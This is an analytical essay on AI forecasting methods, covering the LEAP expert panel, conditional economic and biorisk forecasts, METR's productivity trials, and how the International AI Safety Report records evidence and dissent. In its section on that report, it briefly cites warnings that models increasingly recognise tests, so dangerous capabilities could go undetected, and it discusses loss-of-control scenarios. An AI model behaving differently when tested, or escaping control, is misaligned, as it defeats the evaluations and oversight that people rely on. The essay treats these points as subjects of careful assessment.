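No dataset will show whether AI progress was "rapid" or whether AGI has arrived. For some questions of this kind, LEAP uses the panel's own future opinion as the answer. This makes the forecasts scorable but changes what they mean, and the institute got that meaning wrong in its first report.

In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's November 2025 white paper reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

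Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through it in detail. The institute had mixed up the answers to three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked what share of the panel would choose rapid progress. A footnote described the answers as probabilities of what the panel would choose, but the main text presented them as the probability that progress would be rapid.

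To show why this matters, titotal imagines an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%.

Even if the panel has a 10% chance of erring in each direction, the answer is 28%. Only someone who thinks the panel can't be wrong would always give the two probabilities the same value.

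When a question asks for a share, an expert's best answer can be a number they don't expect to see. Suppose the same expert expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP's scoring rule for this type of question rewards the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is about 35%, even though neither outcome would give a share near that. If the penalty were the absolute distance from the result, the best answer would be 20%.

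Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had a chance of only (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20), or about 5%. Nobody knows what assumptions the panelists made, so the published figure is a poor guide to how likely they thought rapid progress was. Many of them probably misread the question, which was three and a half pages long and mostly described the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it.

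Ezra Karger, one of the leaders of LEAP, defended the format by arguing that the institute can't score a direct question about progress, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He gave the example of a panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. If researchers ask Bob what his peers will say, they can reward his forecast for accuracy and separate it from his own view. Karger added that each of the paper's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so the error doesn't affect them much.

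titotal accepts that the error concerns one question out of 18 and that scorable questions are useful. But one answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects rapid progress and trusts the panel may give the same number as someone who thinks panelists choose at random. titotal suggests asking for all of the following:

- the probability of each scenario
- the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice
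- the share of the panel that would choose the correct scenario, if a given one came true

The institute could score the answers about the panel and still learn what each expert believes. This seems clearly better than the original question and would take each panelist only a few more minutes.

The institute corrected its report, which now describes 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". That wording is accurate, but it doesn't give the probability that most readers want. The correction also doesn't address Bouchard's other objection. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so a panelist who expects less than that has no suitable option.

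In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. For this question, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this agreement happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

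A heading in the institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI but omits the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different people, but it shows that omitting a condition can move a headline date by several years.

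Another complaint about the institute's summaries comes from Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objects that a blog post about a wave published in February 2026 lost the nuance of the full report. That wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters, so the company has an interest in the answer.

### What would follow from rapid progress

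In later waves, panelists often make forecasts that assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. They can then predict the consequences without having to say how likely either scenario is. The table shows some of the experts' median answers from the ninth wave and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth.

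| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts associated rapid progress with both greater danger and better health, but expected hardly any change in life satisfaction. The differences between the columns aren't due to AI alone, since a world with rapid progress would probably also have different investment and laws.

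The panel also gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Unlike the Delphi study, LEAP keeps this question separate from the one about mass death.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used conditional forecasts more thoroughly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and less cited than those on the invitation list, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the economists' responses by experience and continent.

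The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance programmer, as well as most people at most other mental and physical work. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

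The survey asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, but Karger and colleagues report the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The confusion is smaller than in LEAP's first wave because participants gave probabilities rather than shares, but titotal's example of 23% turning into 36% applies directly.

The next table shows median forecasts of annual US economic growth, averaged over five years.

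| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A person's overall forecast should equal the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' medians for the earlier period were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, which gives

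0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%.

The agreement is partly the team's doing, because they contacted participants whose answers contradicted one another and let them revise.

Even with rapid progress, the economists expected growth no faster than the United States had after the Second World War. They expected a larger change in work. They thought the share of adults who have or want a job would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and that AI would cause about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs.

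LEAP panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but expected similar growth if it happened (3.0%, compared with 3.3% in the main study). Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.0%. The professional groups may therefore disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than they did about the questions in the first three waves.

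### Progress or its effects?

Economists may disagree about growth in 2050 because they expect different capabilities from AI or because they expect the same capabilities to affect the economy differently. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mostly about capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by extending LEAP's split between uncertainty and disagreement.

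Let *Y* be growth, *S* the scenario (rapid or not) and *I* a randomly chosen expert. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, and a vertical bar means "given". The total variance is

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *S*, *I*] | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

On the right are, in order, each expert's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, the experts' disagreement about growth within a scenario, and the difference that the scenario makes to average growth. This last term splits again:

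Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) = E[Var(E[*Y* | *S*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *S*] | *I*]).

Here the first part is each expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the second is the experts' disagreement about its probability.

The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

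Their average probability of rapid progress is 25%. A's forecast for that scenario counts four times as much as B's, because A gives it four times the probability, so average growth in it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% without rapid progress. The variance due to the scenario is therefore

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39,

which is 89% of the total of 6.05. The real experts' forecasts look completely different:

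| Source of variance | Invented pair | Real experts, 2030 | Real experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 79% | 69% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16% | 26% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 5% | 4% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 11% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

For 2050, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 26% of the variance, and disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounts for 0.3%. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the figures are 52% and 0.4%. Karger and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Cunningham's view, experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

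The result arises largely because the typical expert expects rapid progress to have little effect on growth. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to the median growth forecast, so even large disagreements about its probability would barely change the overall growth forecast. The invented pair thought it would add between 3.6 and 6 points. Some real experts also expect a large effect. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for 2050 with rapid progress ran from 3.1% to 10%, and the calculation counts that spread as disagreement about economic effects.

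Some of the team's methodological choices favour this conclusion. The team combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which one will happen counts as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, since the experts' median growth forecasts for the two differed by less than a percentage point. The team also capped growth at 10% to limit the influence of outliers, although some experts had forecast much more.

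A more serious problem with the 2050 results is that the scenarios describe AI only in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. Suppose two economists assume slow progress until 2030, but one expects AGI in 2040 and the other doesn't expect it at all. Their growth forecasts for 2050 could differ widely just because they disagree about AI's capabilities, but the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economic effects. The results for 2030 avoid this problem and support the same conclusion, but even very capable AI might not have had time to change the economy by then. A fairer test of Cunningham's view would use scenarios that describe AI's capabilities in 2040 or 2045.

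## Two studies that set expert expectations beside measurements

Most of LEAP's questions won't have answers until 2030 or later. In two studies from July 2025, researchers got some of their answers much sooner. METR measured how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers and compared the result with the predictions of the programmers and outside experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI did well on a virology test, and then found that a model had already done so.

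### A trial with real programming work

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped programmers. In one, AI made developers 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR paid developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

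The 16 developers had spent an average of five years on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The trial ran from February to June 2025. Developers who used AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In total, the 16 developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

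METR defined the tasks before the coin flip and measured how long they took. This mattered because a developer using AI might write longer code or split one change into three, so a count of lines or changes could rise even if no more work got done.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
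| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown may have been small, but all the forecasts were far outside that range. The outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for accurate forecasts, with less for larger errors.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make, and they hardly changed their minds after many hours of using it. If METR had asked only for their impressions at the end, it would have concluded that AI saved them a fifth of their time.

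Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the AI's unreliability and the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects. They warned readers not to assume the same result for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

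### Why the 2025 result is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

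These figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a 30% reduction. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, a trial of the other seven will show a reduction of only 11%.

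METR (2026) concluded, mainly from conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This conclusion is an expert judgment, and the trial data are only weak evidence for the size of the change.

METR has since tried other methods. In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng examined 5,305 AI-assisted coding sessions by seven METR staff from January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and Deng divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratios ranged from 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. Deng treats them as rough upper limits on the gain from AI, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. The ratios also cover only the time spent working with AI. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings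 gets (4 × 4 + 4)/8 = 2.5 times as much done.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median estimates were that AI had increased value by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question, and speed by 3 times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. For March 2025, when that trial was under way, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times. The respondents had different jobs from the developers in the trial, so this estimate and the trial's result could both be right, but the trial is a good reason to distrust such recollections.

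METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, with no group working without AI, so it can't show how much AI speeds people up.

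The 19% slowdown therefore still holds for early 2025, but it poorly describes late 2026. AI very probably speeds up most programmers now, but METR has not measured the size of the speedup as directly as it measured the slowdown.

### A forecast with a condition attached

In the second study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert answered 0.3%.

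The participants then re-estimated the probability under various assumptions about what AI could do by the first quarter of 2026. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Under that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most of the panel had expected.

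The panel had estimated both when AI would match the virologists and how large the risk would be if it did. The test result replaced the first estimate with an observation but did not change the second. A model that reached the required level in April 2025 also meets the condition about early 2026, so the 1.5% risk estimate became the relevant one.

The arithmetic is the same as for the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. If *c* is the probability that the condition is met and *r* is the risk if it isn't, an expert's overall estimate should satisfy

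0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

For an expert who gave the condition a 5% chance, *r* is about 0.24%. Once the expert learns that AI has met the condition, *c* becomes 100% and the overall estimate rises to 1.5%, five times the original. The calculation is only approximate for the panel's medians. If the institute had asked only for the overall risk, the o3 result would have made the 0.3% look outdated, but readers would not have known what should replace it.

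The panel also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. These estimates are also still usable, whatever year the experts expected such an AI to arrive.

A conditional forecast can still be wrong. Experts who expected this test result in the 2030s may have imagined an AI that was also much more capable in other ways. If so, o3's success should worry them less than they had predicted. But a surprise this large might suggest that other dangerous abilities will also arrive early. The 1.5% is best understood as what the experts believed before they knew the result, and it would be useful to ask them again.

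A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't raise their estimates that far. After the o3 result became public, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk in 2028. Their median estimate was still 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This was a different panel, so the low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that any forecaster was inconsistent. But many of the 77 may have doubted that success on this kind of test would carry over to a laboratory.

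### From a test to a laboratory

The same 77 people also predicted the results of a trial that addressed this doubt. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The table compares the median forecasts with the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

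| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Given the group sizes, about five people succeeded without AI and about four with it. Forecasters had underestimated AI's performance on the virology test but overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. This is a reason for caution about any risk model that uses benchmark scores as inputs, such as SaferAI's cyber models.

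AI may have helped novices in the laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a best estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate benefit, a large one or a small disadvantage.

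After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded but only 5% of the other group. Their median estimate was 0.7%. If a repeat does produce such a result, people's reactions can be compared with this forecast.

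### Keeping a usable record

The table shows one way to record the two main cases.

| | Developer trial | Epidemic study |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast | Tasks take 24% to 39% less time with AI | AI matches the virologists after 2030 |
| Measurement | 19% more time | o3 matches them |
| Date of measurement | February–June 2025 | April 2025 |
| Setting | 16 experienced developers on large projects they knew well | Questions about laboratory problems |
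| What the measurement settles | AI's effect on speed in that setting | Whether AI had reached that level by then |
| What remains a judgment | The effect on other work or with newer AI | A 1.5% risk of an epidemic in 2028 |

The measurement needs its own entry, with its date and setting. An entry from July 2025 that includes both is still correct, whereas one that says only "AI slows programmers down by 19%" is now false. The results of the second trial can go below the first measurement, with a note on why METR distrusts them.

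Old forecasts should also stay on file after the result is known. Replacing "after 2030" with "April 2025" deletes the evidence that the panel underestimated AI's progress on the test, and that evidence should affect how much weight the panel's next dates get. Memory can't replace a written record, since the developers in METR's study misremembered whether AI had made them faster.

Finally, the record should specify which part of a conclusion the measurement replaces. The o3 result shows that most of the panel was wrong about a date, but it neither refutes nor confirms their 1.5% estimate of the risk. Likewise, METR's first trial refuted the economists' forecast for 16 developers but not the wider belief that AI helps many programmers.

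### The judgment inside a measurement

Measurements can't be separated completely from judgments. In METR's first trial, tasks took an average of 34% longer with AI before adjustment, and 19% longer after it. The tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, going by the developers' own estimates of how long they would take unaided, and METR corrected for this. The correction is sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on the developers' judgment. The developers also reported their own working times, although METR could check many of these against the screen recordings.

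Somebody also has to decide what to measure. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who found that developers using AI wrote 30% more code but found no significant increase in finished software. The average review of a change took 10.5 days instead of 7. Whether AI made these developers more productive depends on whether one considers the amount of code or the amount of finished software more important.

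METR's investigation at Anthropic raised similar problems. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so interpreting the data still required judgment.

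Expert judgment is most needed when a newer model comes out, because careful trials take months. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, recommends in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that researchers run such trials every six months. Between trials, experts have to estimate how far the last result still applies, which they can do better if they know what caused it. For example, the 2025 slowdown was partly due to the AI's unreliability, which has since been much reduced, and partly to the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, which is still an advantage. An expert could weigh these causes and forecast the result of the same trial with today's models. The forecast would need its own date and range, and should be classed as a judgment until someone runs the trial.

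## How the International AI Safety Report handles evidence, judgment and dissent

Most officials don't have time to read individual forecasting studies, so they rely on official assessments, in which a group of experts summarises the research. It therefore matters whether those experts keep measurements apart from opinions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best-known assessment of AI risk, grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. It summarises research published before December 2025 on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them.

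This is the second full edition. An interim edition came out in 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, as the UK Government records. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the team also published an update in October 2025 because it thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

### Who writes and reviews it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it. Outside specialists check early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept.

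Governments therefore can't veto a sentence in the AI report, but they approve the summaries for policymakers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. That approval gives them a reason to stand by the result but also a chance to soften it. The UK has a larger role in the AI report than other countries. Its government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

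None of the writers lists a leading AI developer as an employer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 18 organisations that reviewed the report on behalf of industry.

### Findings, opinions and gaps

Under "Evidence gaps" headings, the report lists what nobody knows yet. In the section on jobs, for example, it says that most studies measure which occupations AI could affect, because data on who actually uses it are scarce.

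The International AI Safety Report doesn't put measurements and opinions under separate headings, so readers have to tell them apart by the wording. A passage on whether AI will speed up AI research makes the distinction well. "AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% probability" to six years' worth of progress soon happening in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. The report then gives empirical evidence from a test in which AI agents beat humans at two-hour research tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. The passage makes clear which figures are beliefs, whose they are and that the two groups disagree. However, it omits how many people answered and how much each group disagreed internally, and its deadline of "the next few years" is vague.

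The executive summary is less careful about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It states that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", as if this were an observed fact. This is a judgment based partly on tests, but the summary doesn't say whose judgment it is or how sure they are. The same paragraph warns that models increasingly recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The 2025 edition attributed the same judgment to a broad consensus of experts, and added that experts differed greatly on how likely loss of control was in the next several years.

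The report gives probabilities for some milestones, including the LEAP panel's forecast for the FrontierMath test. That forecast turned out to be far too low, which anyone can see because it included a number and a date.

For AI progress as a whole, the report instead uses four OECD scenarios, which range from a plateau to AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive work by 2030. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and give no probabilities, so almost any outcome would be consistent with what they wrote. They could have given probabilities, as the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did for three similar scenarios. The executive summary also gives no probability of extinction, unlike the AI Impacts surveys.

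Some of the report's projections were soon out of date. The report put the 80% time horizon at 30 minutes, doubling every seven months. At that rate it would take about 18 months to reach three hours, but METR reported a horizon of just over three hours in May 2026, three months after the report was published. The report had made clear that its projections extrapolated a trend, so readers could replace the old figures without guessing what else depended on them.

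### Whose disagreement?

The International AI Safety Report often notes that experts disagree, and sometimes explains why. For example, some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, while others expect it to reduce jobs and wages significantly. The report attributes this partly to disagreement about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. This explanation is more useful than an average of the forecasts, but "some" and "others" don't show whether experts are evenly split or nearly unanimous.

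The introduction says the report's own contributors also "differ on some points", but it doesn't identify the people or the points. The disclaimer says the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, including the chair. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether a contributor wrote the sentence about loss of control or objected to it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, has a similar disclaimer. Its 40 members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning they are not unanimous, and none has to endorse every point. Its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, and it lists questions on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to faster growth. But this list doesn't show which members objected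 to which findings.

Older institutions have ways to record dissent. Under IPCC procedures, if governments can't agree when approving a report, the panel explains the differing views and records them on request. US intelligence estimates can print an agency's dissent beside the majority view. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence didn't make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, and because its objection was in writing, investigators could later ask why so few people had heeded it.

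### Words tied to numbers

"General-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", Bengio and colleagues write, but their introduction doesn't define "likely". The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both define such words. Sherman Kent's colleagues largely ignored his request to assign them fixed odds, but a directive called ICD 203 now does this for American intelligence analysts. It also requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgments.

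| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60% chance "likely" but climate scientists would not, so a report that uses such words needs to define the probability range for each.

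The IPCC also has a second scale, for how well founded a statement is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the studies. They rate agreement separately, as low, medium or high. Together, the two ratings inform a confidence level, from very low to very high. Authors add a likelihood term only if they have some basis for a probability, such as a formal elicitation of experts' views.

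Here is how the scheme might apply to the claim that AI has reduced employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to it.

1. **Separate the observation from the cause.** The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. That is a measurement. That AI caused the fall is an inference.
2. **Rate the evidence for the inference.** Several American studies found a decline among younger but not older workers, and a British one found that exposed firms had slowed their hiring of juniors. But these studies are observational, and most use exposure as a stand-in for actual use. A reasonable rating is medium.
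3. **Rate the agreement.** Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Denmark's labour market is different, so this doesn't refute the American findings, but researchers clearly don't yet agree on what AI is doing to jobs. A reasonable rating is low.
4. **State the confidence.** Medium evidence and low agreement suggest low confidence.
5. **Add a likelihood only if there is a basis for one.** If a panel of labour economists gave the causal claim a median probability of 70%, with little disagreement, the authors could call it "likely". Without such a survey they should leave the word out.

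The result would read: "Employment among young workers in exposed occupations has fallen relative to that of other workers. AI has contributed to this fall (medium evidence, low agreement, low confidence)." Another assessor might rate the agreement as medium. Although the ratings are also judgments, they would make clear what the two assessors disagree about.

Verbal scales work badly for rare disasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38% by 2100 and 0.0001% by 2030. The IPCC would call both "exceptionally unlikely", although one is 3,800 times the other, and ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%. For such risks, it is better to give the probabilities themselves, along with how many people were asked and the range of their answers.

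### Rules on conflicts of interest

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require candidates for the UN's AI panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) had only encouraged disclosure. The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after outside reviewers criticised it for not having one. The table compares these rules with the AI Safety Report's published account of its process.

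| Remedy | AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lists contributors' affiliations | Confidential forms, which officials review | At nomination and afterwards |
| Recusal or exclusion | No stated rule | Excludes people with unresolved conflicts, with rare, publicly explained exceptions | No rule in the resolution |
| Balance | Reviewers from governments, companies and civil society | Author teams with a range of views and regions | At most two members per nationality or affiliation |
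| Reporting by group | Only in some forecasts it quotes | Not required | Not required |

Readers can't use disclosures they can't see, and the UN resolution doesn't require the panel to publish its members' declarations of interest. The panel's report lists each member's country but not their employer, although the UN's FAQ confirms that some members come from the private sector. The AI Safety Report is more open about affiliations, but readers have to connect them with the text themselves. For example, it presents AI that doesn't act as an agent as a possible safeguard, and Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build such AI. He may simply believe in the idea, but a note beside the passage would let readers decide.

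The AI Safety Report also discloses conflicts of interest in its sources by marking references from AI companies with an asterisk. The 2025 edition defined these as company publications and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. The references for GPT-5 and for Microsoft's figures on AI use have an asterisk. Google DeepMind co-developed AlphaFold 3, but the reference for that system has no asterisk, probably because it is a journal article and not a preprint. Peer review may catch errors in such an article, but the company still has a stake in the result.

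Recusal keeps a person with a stake out of a particular decision, and exclusion keeps them out altogether. Both work well when people without a stake know as much. Climate science meets that condition fairly well, since most climate modellers work at universities and public institutes. But in AI, the private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the UN panel, and few outsiders have studied the newest ones closely. It is probably better there to let company staff supply facts and answer questions, but have others write the conclusions.

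Even a panel with no company employees would face a conflict of interest in its data. The UN panel points out that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Without independent access to the models, any panel would still depend on those results.

**Balanced panels** prevent one interest from dominating, provided that the organisers balance the relevant interests. The UN allows its panel at most two members per affiliation, but that limit would still allow a panel of 40 with two people from each of 20 AI companies. National interests matter as well. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the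 panel.

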